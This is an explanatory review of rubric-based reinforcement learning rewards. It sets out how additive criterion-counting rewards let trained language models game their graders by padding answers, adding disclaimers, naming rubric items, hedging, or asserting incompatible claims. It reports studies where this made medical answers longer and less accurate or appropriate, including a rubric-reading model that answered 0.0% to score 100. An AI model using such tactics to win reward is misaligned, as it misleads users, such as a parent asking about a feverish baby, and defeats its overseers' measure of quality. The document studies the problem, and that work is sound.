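# Exhaustive coverage, hedging and contradictory answers under rewards that count satisfied criteria

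## How does a reward that counts satisfied criteria work?

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on questions that have no single checkable answer. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for judging a response, usually specific to one prompt. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response. A grader (usually another language model, also called a "judge" or "verifier") decides whether the response satisfies each criterion, and the weighted share of satisfied criteria becomes the reward. Training then shifts the policy towards higher-reward responses.

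A reward that counts satisfied criteria gives credit for what a response contains. If extra text carries little penalty, the policy may score higher by naming every plausible diagnosis, hedging each recommendation, or even including two incompatible claims in the same answer. Responses do grow longer under such rewards. It is harder to say whether models also learn to hedge and contradict themselves for credit, because that depends on how the reward adds up the criteria.

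### Questions without an answer key

Reinforcement learning has worked best for language models in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *RubricHub* that most real queries are open-ended and have no ground-truth answer. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe gives creative writing and scientific reasoning as examples.

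The older approach was to have people compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that such models need many comparisons and tend to overfit to superficial features such as response length. A rubric instead states the standard in words that anyone can read and dispute.

Rubrics are also useful when an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers work that adds rubrics to a right-or-wrong signal because a correct final answer can come from bad reasoning.

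### One question, from prompt to update

Gunjal and colleagues print a complete example from their medical training set. A man of 50 weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood, with a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of −40 mEq/L. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but correcting the whole deficit quickly is dangerous, so the data set's reference answer is about 150 mEq to begin with.

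GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read question and reference answer and wrote seven criteria with weights from 5 down to −1. Five of them are enough to show the arithmetic. In the real training run the policy, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Suppose here that it writes only three:

- Response A recommends about 150 mEq over four hours, explains that a full correction at once would be risky, and stops.
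- Response B works through the formula, arrives at 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, with no warning.
- Response C goes through the formula, remarks on how severe the acidosis is, explains the partial correction and recommends 150 mEq.

The grader checks each response against each criterion. The wording of the criteria below is shortened, and the responses and verdicts are invented for illustration.

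| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | no | no | yes |
| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risks of overcorrection | −1 | no | yes | no |
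| **Reward** | | 9/16 = 0.56 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 16/16 = 1.00 |

The reward is

$$R = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of satisfied criteria}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

The positive weights add up to 5 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 16, which is the denominator for every response to this prompt. Dividing by this total makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The grader decides each criterion separately, and the scheme is additive, so points from one criterion can make up for a miss on another.

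A response "satisfies" a criterion when the criterion's description is true of it, so a response that satisfies a criterion with a negative weight has the fault described and loses points. Response B earns 5 for the formula and loses 1 for the reckless dose. HealthBench, a medical test set from OpenAI, calculates its basic score this way, before any adjustment for length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) states the rule that faults subtract points from the numerator and the denominator includes only positive points. A response with several faults and few merits can therefore score below zero.

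Other versions of the formula give credit for avoiding the fault. Mahmoud and colleagues train with a reward that adds the absolute value of each negative weight to the denominator and credits the response with that value when the fault is absent. In our example, response A would get (9 + 1)/17, or 0.59, and a blank page would get 1/17 because it makes no mistakes. On HealthBench, Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model scores 0.212 by the original rule and 0.474 by theirs for the same responses, though the two rules rank successive stages of training in the same order. Gunjal and colleagues also reworded their negative criteria in positive form for training ("The response avoids misinformation") and replaced the numerical weights with four fixed values, from 1.0 for an essential criterion to 0.3 for an optional one.

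The reward also depends on the grader's instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues tell their graders to mark a criterion with several parts as satisfied only if the response meets every part. However, if the criterion introduces its items with "such as", "for example" or "including", one item is enough.

What remains is to turn scores into a change in the model. Gunjal and colleagues use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO compares several responses to one prompt with each other. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a calculation that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes as

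$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses. The update makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, within limits on how far the policy may move at a time. In the example the average is 0.60, and the three responses get −0.14 (A), −1.15 (B) and +1.29 (C).

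Response A has the right dose and the reason for it, and the update still makes it slightly less likely. Without response C in the group, A would have scored above average and become more likely. A response's score affects the update only through comparison with the rest of the group, so training keeps pushing a policy that already does well toward whichever of its samples satisfies one more criterion. Gunjal and colleagues ran 300 training steps like this.

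Another version doesn't add up points. The grader sees the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over a grader that rated responses without a rubric. With the additive version, however, one can see where each point came from.

### Who writes the criteria

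Language models other than the one being trained write most of the criteria. The two training sets of Gunjal and colleagues, one for medicine and one for science, each hold about 20,000 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. GPT-4o wrote the medical criteria and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, wrote the scientific ones, both guided by reference answers. This guidance seems to help. When o3-mini wrote criteria for HealthBench prompts, the policy trained on them scored 35.9% on held-out HealthBench conversations if o3-mini had seen reference answers and 32.4% if it had not. Criteria written by human experts gave 34.8%, so by this measure the models' criteria were about as good for training as the experts'.

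Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, apply the idea to everyday requests. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each instruction, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read responses of uneven quality from smaller models and wrote yes-or-no questions about the ways a response could fail, each with an importance from 0 to 100. The grader scores a response out of 100 on each question, and a small program helps with questions that code can check, such as the number of commas. The weighted average of these scores determines which of two responses is better. The policy then learns from the pair by direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. This replaces GRPO, but the score behind each pair is again a weighted sum over a list.

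RubricHub has much longer rubrics. Li and colleagues assembled about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and general chat. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proposed criteria for each question, which were then merged. A model then compared two strong answers and added criteria to distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. The medical and writing questions end up with more than 30 criteria each on average, and even a strong model, Qwen3-235B, satisfies criteria that carry only about 60% of the total weight.

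Unlike all of these, HealthBench was written by physicians. OpenAI built it to test models, and it contains 5,000 conversations about health and, according to Gunjal and colleagues, 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Each conversation has its own rubric, which lists what a response should gain or lose points for. Researchers also use HealthBench for training, as Gunjal and colleagues did with 3,500 of its prompts.

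### Coverage and precision

People who build search engines measure them by recall and precision. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the engine finds, and precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. An engine that returns every document has perfect recall but very low precision.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, apply precision and recall to rubrics. The reward in the formula above is a form of recall, since it measures how much of the desired content appears in the response. They call it "rubric recall"; a plainer word is coverage. Precision is the share of the response's statements that are both correct and needed, which Ryu and colleagues count in units of about one sentence. If response C had ten sentences, six of them both correct and needed, its precision would be 0.6. Its coverage would still be 1.00, because coverage divides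 by the weight in the rubric, while precision divides by the amount of text in the response.

### Criteria for including and criteria for avoiding

A rubric could in principle enforce precision by itself if enough of its criteria concerned what to leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues divided criteria into presence-based ones, which a response satisfies by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and absence-based ones, which it satisfies by avoiding something. Two of their presence-based examples from RubricHub are "Lists at least three symptoms of X" and a requirement that the response advise the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting. Absence-based examples include RubricHub's "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria" and a criterion that requires an answer free of medically incorrect statements and internal contradictions. HealthBench often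 penalizes unwanted content with negative points instead, for instance when a response lists a hormonal contraceptive among the non-hormonal ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts in their RubricHub data. Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Their explanation for the imbalance seems right: one can list the facts an answer should contain, but hardly all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

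A criterion with a negative weight can also reward adding text. For the medical rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues instructed the model that wrote them to begin every negative criterion with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A "Does not mention" criterion penalises an omission, so the policy can avoid the penalty by adding a sentence. The fifth criterion in the bicarbonate example is partly of this kind. Response B could regain its lost point by mentioning the risks of overcorrection while still recommending the dangerous dose.

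Appending three paragraphs on the history of bicarbonate therapy to response C would leave its reward at 1.00. No criterion concerns history, so the numerator stays at 16, and the denominator stays at 16 because it depends only on the rubric. A false date in one of the new paragraphs wouldn't change the reward either. Ryu and colleagues note more generally that coverage leaves redundant, unnecessary and false content unpenalised unless a criterion names the failure. A rubric's author can write such a criterion, and Gunjal and colleagues' instructions allow for one on conciseness, as an optional item with a weight of 1 or 2.

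## Why does it pay to add more, to hedge and to state incompatible claims?

Response C in the bicarbonate example already had full marks, so extra paragraphs could not raise its reward, but most responses fall well short. The policy also writes without seeing the rubric, since Mahmoud and colleagues give it only the user's message during training. Each further sentence is therefore a guess at what the rubric contains, and a wrong guess usually doesn't lower the reward.

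### The value of one more sentence

Let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$, $W$ the sum of the positive weights, and $p_i$ the probability that the grader marks the criterion as satisfied. The expected reward of a response is the sum of all the $w_i p_i$, divided by $W$. Adding a sentence changes each $p_i$ by some amount $\Delta_i$, which is zero for most criteria. If the scheme also charges an amount $c$ for the extra text, the expected reward changes by

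$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i \; - \; c$$

Adding a sentence almost never makes a presence-based criterion less likely to pass. Losses come only from $c$, faults with negative weights, and criteria that reward leaving something out. Where none of these applies, any sentence with a positive chance of matching a criterion is worth adding.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on how rubric rewards add up their criteria, includes a rubric for a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and wants to know the cause. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury after a collision earns 7 points, or 0.030 of the reward. If there were only a one in ten chance that the rubric had a criterion for whiplash, the sentence would still add 0.003 to the reward on average. Another criterion gives 8 points for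 repeating the user's statement that the pains followed a car accident.

In many schemes $c$ is zero. The reward in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which follows RubricHub's, depends only on the criteria, their weights and the grader's verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* deducts for length, but only beyond 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so below that the whiplash sentence is worth adding if it has any chance of a match. Beyond 4,096 tokens, the deduction grows linearly to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. A sentence of 30 tokens in that range lowers the reward by about 0.0037, so the whiplash sentence is worth adding there if its chance of a match exceeds 12%.

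The formula counts each criterion only once, so the second sentence about whiplash adds nothing to the score. This creates an incentive to cover more points instead of repeating the same one.

Even a gain of 0.03 can shape a model, because GRPO, the training method described above, divides by the standard deviation of the group, so only the size of a gain relative to the other differences in the group matters. Suppose seven of eight responses score 0.60, and the eighth is the same except for the whiplash sentence and scores 0.63. The eighth then gets an $A_i$ of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Both figures would be the same if the sentence had added only 0.003. Responses in real groups differ in many other ways, which outweigh a small gain in any one group, but these other differences tend to average out over thousands of groups.

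Here $p_i$ is the probability that the grader gives credit, and graders sometimes do so wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with a panel of three stronger models on answers from an untrained policy. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave credit against the panel's majority in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria and 19.8% of those on scientific ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%. Such mistakes raise the expected value of a sentence that nearly meets a criterion.

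### Two causes and one criterion

Suppose a criterion awards 5 points for stating the true cause of a symptom. Based on what the policy has learned, the cause is A with 60% probability and B with 40%. A response that commits to A earns 3 points on average. A response that asserts A in one paragraph and B in another always contains the true cause, so it earns all 5 points if the grader only looks for the right claim.

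A response can also mention both honestly by calling A probable and B possible. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, distinguishes such hedging from contradiction in its grading instructions. A response contradicts itself if it keeps two claims about the same thing that cannot both be true, as when it identifies a person as the fourth from the left and then concludes "the fifth". Alternatives marked by words such as "possibly" and "more likely" do not count as contradictions, and neither do results that depend on a stated assumption.

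How these answers compare depends on how the grader reads the criterion. The table gives the average points out of 5.

| Answer | Any mention of the true cause is enough | The response must state it as fact | The response must state it as the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Probably A, possibly B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The cause is A; later, the cause is B | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A lenient grader gives the hedge the same score as the contradiction, so any penalty for contradictions makes the hedge the better choice. Contradiction scores higher than hedging only in the middle column, where the grader requires a definite statement but ignores what the rest of the response asserts. This behavior is plausible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* prompts its grader to check the response against every criterion independently, and a criterion that requires A does not mention B.

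Suppose the rubric also has a penalty of $v$ points for contradictions, and the grader detects them with probability $q$. Asserting both causes now earns $5 - qv$ on average, compared with 3 for committing to A. The penalty deters the contradiction only if

$$qv > 2$$

The penalty must exceed 2 points if the grader catches every contradiction, 4 if it catches half, and 8 if it catches a quarter. Eight points is more than the criterion is worth. The calculation is the same if the scheme instead awards $v$ points for consistency and withholds them from a contradictory response.

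For a criterion of weight $w$ and a best guess that is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty $qv$ makes asserting every answer unprofitable when $qv > w(1-p)$. If the criterion is worth 5 points, the penalty must exceed 0.5 points when the policy is 90% confident in one answer, and 3.75 points when four causes are equally likely. The gain from asserting everything is therefore largest when the best guess is least likely to be right, which is also when a confident false statement is most likely to mislead the reader.

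Some rubrics may contradict themselves. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a language model to rewrite rubrics and warns it that some of the original items may "reward mutually exclusive answers". If one criterion gives 5 points for A and another gives 5 for B, a response that asserts both earns 10, even though they can't both be true. The warning doesn't show how often this happens, but the risk seems real for RubricHub because Li and colleagues merged criteria that several models had generated separately.

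### Both sides of a contested question

The same calculation applies to questions of judgement, such as whether a city should charge drivers for entering the centre. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the main argument on one side, and the prompt doesn't indicate which. If both sides are equally likely, arguing one scores 2.5 points on average and arguing both scores 5. If the rubric instead gives 5 points for each argument, the two-sided answer scores 10 and the one-sided answer 5.

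A penalty for contradictions should not apply here, because the charge can both reduce traffic and burden poorer commuters. A criterion that gives $u$ points for taking a clear position might help. The one-sided answer then earns $2.5 + u$, which beats a survey without a verdict if $u$ is above 2.5. But a survey that ends with one sentence in favour of the charge earns $5 + u$, so this criterion would probably lead to surveys that end with a verdict but are no shorter.

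Some criteria reward caution directly. The accident rubric awards 9 points for avoiding a single certain diagnosis, more than for describing whiplash. This is medically sensible, since two symptoms aren't enough to diagnose a crash victim. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a healthcare provider carry 8.4% of the weight in RubricHub and 18.6% in HealthBench. A policy can add such a disclaimer to nearly every medical answer. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, guards against systematic hedging by reducing the reward for captions with more than a few uncertain phrases.

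Other rubrics reward answers that don't hedge. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One task requires a single definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the documents report no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for it that gives 15 of its 100 points for using no hedging or uncertainty language, another 15 for a percentage with one decimal place, and 20 for the figure 0.0%. The honest answer, that the evidence supports no such number, scored 36. A model that had read the rubric and was trying to maximise its score answered 0.0% and scored 100.

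The task itself had forbidden hedging, so the rubric was applying the task's instructions, though too strictly. Still, the example limits what we can conclude from the arithmetic above. Almost any rubric made up mostly of presence-based criteria creates an incentive to add text, but whether it creates an incentive to hedge depends on how the criteria treat uncertainty and how the grader reads them.

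### Easy points and hard points

A rubric weights each criterion without regard to how hard it is to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care) with a reminder to drink enough fluids. If the two have equal weights, they add the same amount to the reward, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy may not reliably have, while almost any language model can write the reminder.

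Training widens the difference because the policy learns from comparisons between its own samples, so it can only learn a behaviour that some of them already show. That paper draws eight responses per prompt. The percentages below are invented, as the paper does not give them. If 30% of the policy's responses include the reminder, a group of eight has a 94% chance of containing at least one that does. If only 2% get a difficult triage decision right, the chance is 15%. The easy criterion therefore affects the update in almost every group, and the hard one only occasionally.

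Giving important criteria larger weights would increase the points earned for meeting the hard ones, but the weights have to differ a lot to offset such a gap. In the accident rubric, listing concrete warning signs that call for urgent care earns 10 points, while repeating that there was an accident earns 8.

A length limit adds to the pressure. Mahmoud and colleagues cap responses at 2,000 tokens, so near the cap, adding one sentence means leaving out another. A policy that maximises its reward would then use the text that earns the most per token, which favours a line that names three conditions over a paragraph that works out which of them the patient has.

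### What single edits earn

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the incentive without training a model. It edits an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, making one kind of change at a time, and records the effect on the additive reward, which is scored out of 100.

Naming a concrete item from the rubric without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points (interval 5.9 to 8.7), while naming only the topic changed it by −0.4. So the grader credited recognisable items rather than any vaguely relevant phrase. Recommending a risky, unnecessary test changed the reward by +0.3, since no criterion forbade it. Deleting the key recommendation changed it by −0.9.

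A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Of the four edits, only naming an item has a clear effect. The effects of the needless test and the deletion are within the noise, which is worrying because a good reward would have fallen sharply in both cases. If the two effects add up, an answer that loses its main advice and gains one named item scores about 6 points higher. However, the deletion result may understate how much the reward falls when the advice is missing entirely, because the edit removes only one key sentence and some answers may have given the same advice elsewhere.

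The paper repeats the test in three other domains and compares naming an item with adding real substance that nobody requested.

| Domain | Naming an item | Adding substance | Naming as a share of substance | Naming edits that left the reward unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 32% | 37 of 300 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 13% | 66 of 300 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 7% | 71 of 300 |
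| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −8% | 195 of 300 |

Name-dropping raises scores in medicine and to some extent in dialogue, but has no detectable effect in writing or science. The science criteria require steps such as deriving a threshold energy from a conserved quantity, which a response cannot do just by mentioning the quantity. The science rubrics are also much shorter, with 7.5 criteria per question compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so a name has fewer chances to match one. According to the paper, four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's shape.

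Adding substance raises the reward in science too. The paper describes the added material as correct and relevant but not required by any criterion. A grader that applied the criteria literally would have given no credit for it, so either the material overlapped with the criteria or the grader was generous. A separate criterion, not counted in the reward, required a response to contain only helpful material and avoid repetition. Adding substance lowered the share of answers that passed this criterion by 25 to 38 percentage points, and adding a name lowered it by 17 to 29.

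The position of the added material made little difference to the reward. In medicine the reward rose by 41.4 points when the paper appended material to the answer and by 40.3 when it worked a similar amount into the answer; in science the figures were 19.5 and 18.4. Only 35 medical and 108 scientific answers allowed a fair comparison, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a policy gains little reward from fitting new material into the argument rather than appending it.

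### What a rubric can take away

Whether penalties can offset these gains depends on how much weight rubrics give them. Absence-based criteria carry only a small share of the weight, and Mahmoud and colleagues' finer categories show how the points are distributed.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight, RubricHub | Share of weight, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| A specific statement appears | 49.4% | 31.6% |
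| Several items or entities appear | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| A safety disclaimer appears | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| A topic appears | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Something forbidden is absent | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| The content is correct | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The last category includes RubricHub's criterion against medical errors and internal contradictions. In a 100-point rubric, this whole category would have 3.6 points on average. For causes A and B, a penalty of 3.6 would deter the contradiction if the grader caught more than 56% of such cases. But a response can fail this criterion only once, so further contradictions or errors lose no more points. If two causes are uncertain and the response asserts both candidates for each, it gains 4 points and still loses at most 3.6.

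Many responses already lose those points at the start of training. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained policy satisfied criteria of this type only 36.2% of the time. When a response already fails such a criterion, adding a false statement loses no further points unless another criterion covers it.

The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's author cannot list every possible error. A catch-all criterion ("contains no incorrect statements") avoids the need for a list, but the grader then has to check every claim against its own knowledge. That is harder than looking for a sentence that the criterion describes, so the criteria with little weight (small $v$) probably also have a low probability of detection (small $q$).

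### From incentive to behaviour

These arguments identify which responses would score highest, but leave open whether training finds them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* says that its own version of the argument is not a proof of where the optimiser ends up. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise call their evidence correlational. Presence-based scores and response length rose together during their training, but they did not change the balance of the criteria to test whether length would change too.

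A policy produces varied responses, and the update strengthens whatever the better-scoring ones have in common. The policy doesn't work out that B has a 40% chance and then decide to assert it. Ordinary samples differ in the additional items they include, so nearly every group gives the update something to strengthen. Contradictions on the main point may be far rarer. With 64 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and 300 steps, a run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* produces 153,600 responses. If one in 10,000 asserted two incompatible causes, there would be about 15 examples, and some of those would score lower than others in their group for unrelated reasons.

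## How much longer, and how much worse, do answers get under rubric training?

Length bias is older than rubric training, and avoiding it was one reason for using rubrics. It affects both reward models trained on human preferences and language models that act as graders. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites two 2024 papers on it, *A Long Way to Go* by Singhal and colleagues and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by Dubois and colleagues.

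Complaints about verbosity under rubric rewards appeared in 2025. According to Ryu and colleagues, the team that trained on checklists for WildChat instructions noticed that answers had verbose preambles and added general criteria against excessive and off-topic content. Mahmoud and colleagues mention another 2025 paper, by He and colleagues, in which models added wordy evaluations of their own answers, and these evaluations misled the grader.

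### Three medical experiments

Three papers published between May and October 2026 measured the effect over whole training runs. In all three, researchers trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on RubricHub's medical questions with the standard additive reward.

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Ryu and colleagues | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
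| Grader in training | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Doubao-mini |
| Average length in characters | 2,086 → 5,778 | 2,432 → 9,195 | about 3,000 → 11,700 |
| Coverage | 29.2% → 42.7% (RubricHub) | 22.6% → 35.7% (RubricHub) | 26.6% → 32.1% (HealthBench) |
| Rubric-free judging | base model preferred on 78.4% of prompts | trained model wins 3.1% against the base | base model preferred in 65.7% or 93.6% of decided pairs, depending on the grader |

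Coverage, the measure that the training optimises, rose in all three runs. Mahmoud and colleagues show most directly how much the apparent success of training depends on the measure. They had three strong models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compare the trained policy's answers with the base model's, with and without the rubric. The graders preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both procedures gave a clear majority on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the trained policy won with the rubric but lost without it.

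The rubric-free graders also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and gave it an overall score. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions with GPT-5.4 as the only grader.

| Quality | Mahmoud and colleagues | Ryu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 (+1.07) | 4.83 → 5.34 (+0.51) |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 (−0.85) | 4.90 → 3.77 (−1.13) |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 (−2.91) | 5.58 → 1.14 (−4.44) |
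| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 (−1.10) | 5.95 → 4.05 (−1.90) |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 (−0.15) | 5.46 → 4.98 (−0.48) |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 (−1.02) | 4.94 → 3.29 (−1.65) |

Only completeness improved. In the second experiment the answers became far longer than in the first but gained only half as much completeness.

The two experiments produced different results even though they began with the same model and the same 12,519 training questions. They used different graders, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained for five passes through the questions, compared with three for Ryu and colleagues. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a weaker grader, answers grew by a factor of 4.1 instead of 2.8. The exact multiple is therefore weak evidence about rubric rewards in general.

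The measured length may understate how strongly training favored long answers in Ryu and colleagues' run. They used a limit of 2,000 tokens, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English text. Answers averaged 9,195 characters, so if the limit also applied in testing, many probably reached it and would otherwise have been longer.

Ryu and colleagues also measured precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and needed. It fell from 46.6% to 25.5% after training. If sentences are of similar length, we estimate that the correct and needed part of an average answer roughly doubled, from about 1,100 characters to about 2,300, while the rest grew about fivefold, from about 1,300 to about 6,900.

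In one of their examples, a user with a recurring cough asks whether allergies can cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model gives a reasonable answer, signs off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, and then starts again under the heading "Additional Note". It signs off a second time, continues with "Detailed Information", signs off a third time and begins "Detailed Medication Guidance", where the printed answer breaks off mid-sentence. By then it has recommended the antihistamine cetirizine in four places.

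Repeating cetirizine should earn nothing, but the restarts also add mentions of warning signs of a severe allergic reaction, air filters, and another drug, montelukast, any of which may match a criterion.

### Which criteria the longer answers satisfy

Mahmoud and colleagues' results by type of criterion fit the expectation that policies gain the easy points first. The share of criteria satisfied rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% before training to 60.4% after. It rose from 35.0% to 58.4% for criteria that ask only for a topic to appear, and from 28.0% to 46.1% for those that ask for several items. It rose less, from 21.1% to 33.7%, for criteria that ask for a specific statement, which require the policy to know the fact.

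Overall, satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose by 14.9 percentage points, from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell by 2.0 points, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The fall came from criteria that forbid something, where satisfaction dropped from 59.4% to 53.0%. It rose slightly for those that require correct content. Ryu and colleagues found almost the same split in their own run, where satisfaction rose by 15.0 points on presence-based criteria and fell by 3.2 on absence-based ones.

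Multiplying each criterion type's gain by its share of the weight shows where the additional reward came from. Disclaimers hold 8.4% of the weight in RubricHub but supplied about 2.9 points of the policy's 13.5-point gain, or more than a fifth. Specific statements supplied about 6.2 points, nearly half. Some of the gain in coverage is probably real medical content, in line with the estimate that useful material doubled in Ryu and colleagues' run. For example, one specific-statement criterion requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which someone asking about anaemia in pregnancy might well want to know.

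### More claims at a similar error rate

Longer answers might be worse because the policy becomes less accurate, or just because they contain more claims that could be wrong. To investigate this, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the total and incorrect factual claims in answers to 200 questions at eight stages of training.

A simple comparison across questions would mislead, because hard questions lead to both lower coverage and more errors. To remove this effect, they subtracted each question's own average from every measurement:

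$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is a measurement, such as the number of claims, for question $i$ at stage $t$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the eight stages. The correlations then show which measurements change together for the same question during training.

Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims (correlation +0.44) and more incorrect claims (+0.20), but their error rate, the share of claims that are wrong, was no higher (−0.01). Satisfying more absence-based criteria was uncorrelated with the number of claims and weakly correlated with a lower error rate (−0.12).

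Suppose an answer grows from 20 claims with 2 errors to 50 claims with 5 errors. The graders' instructions for factual correctness give 5 points for one or two errors, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more, so the answer would fall from 5 points to 1 even though its error rate stays at 10%. The drop of 0.85 in factual correctness therefore doesn't have to mean that the policy lost medical knowledge. A patient may still care more about the number of errors than the rate, because a wrong dose is dangerous even if the rest of the answer is true.

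These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because subtracting each question's average removes differences between questions but not changes over the course of training. Coverage and the number of claims both rose during the run, and two quantities that rise together will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The error rate may also not stay steady in other settings. On HealthBench, where answers grew by a factor of 1.7, Mahmoud and colleagues describe the error rate as generally level or rising over training.

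### "My baby has a fever"

A long answer can also fail a reader by burying the part that matters, even if it contains no false statements. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures this with HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which physicians wrote for recurring situations such as a possible emergency. These criteria are separate from the ones for individual conversations, and the training never used them. The paper calls the score on them "appropriateness", in contrast to coverage.

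Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The authors repeated the training with three random seeds, and appropriateness ended at 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1, so the fall is much larger than the variation between runs. Appropriateness also fell in a model with eight billion parameters, from 62.5 to 29.5.

More than 60% of the drop in appropriateness came in the first sixth of training. The authors trained the smaller model again and tested it every 50 steps on 300 questions. Its appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 after 300 steps. Stopping a run when quality begins to slip is a common precaution against over-optimisation, but this run would have had to stop almost immediately.

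The paper's clearest example is a response to the five-word message "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters, about 1,800 words, which would take a parent around seven minutes to read. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged that the answer failed both of the physician-written criteria that apply to this message.

Under the first criterion, the response should recommend care urgently enough without being alarmist, and the referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking help. An answer that contains the right advice can still fail if other text dilutes it so much that the parent can't easily find it. In another of the paper's examples, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

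The second criterion concerns missing information. The message doesn't give the baby's age or temperature, so the response should either ask for the facts that decide whether this is an emergency or give separate advice for the likely cases. The policy had learned to add material, but not necessarily what this reader needed. Its 1,800-word response failed this criterion, although it had room for a question about the baby's age or a sentence beginning "If your baby is under three months old".

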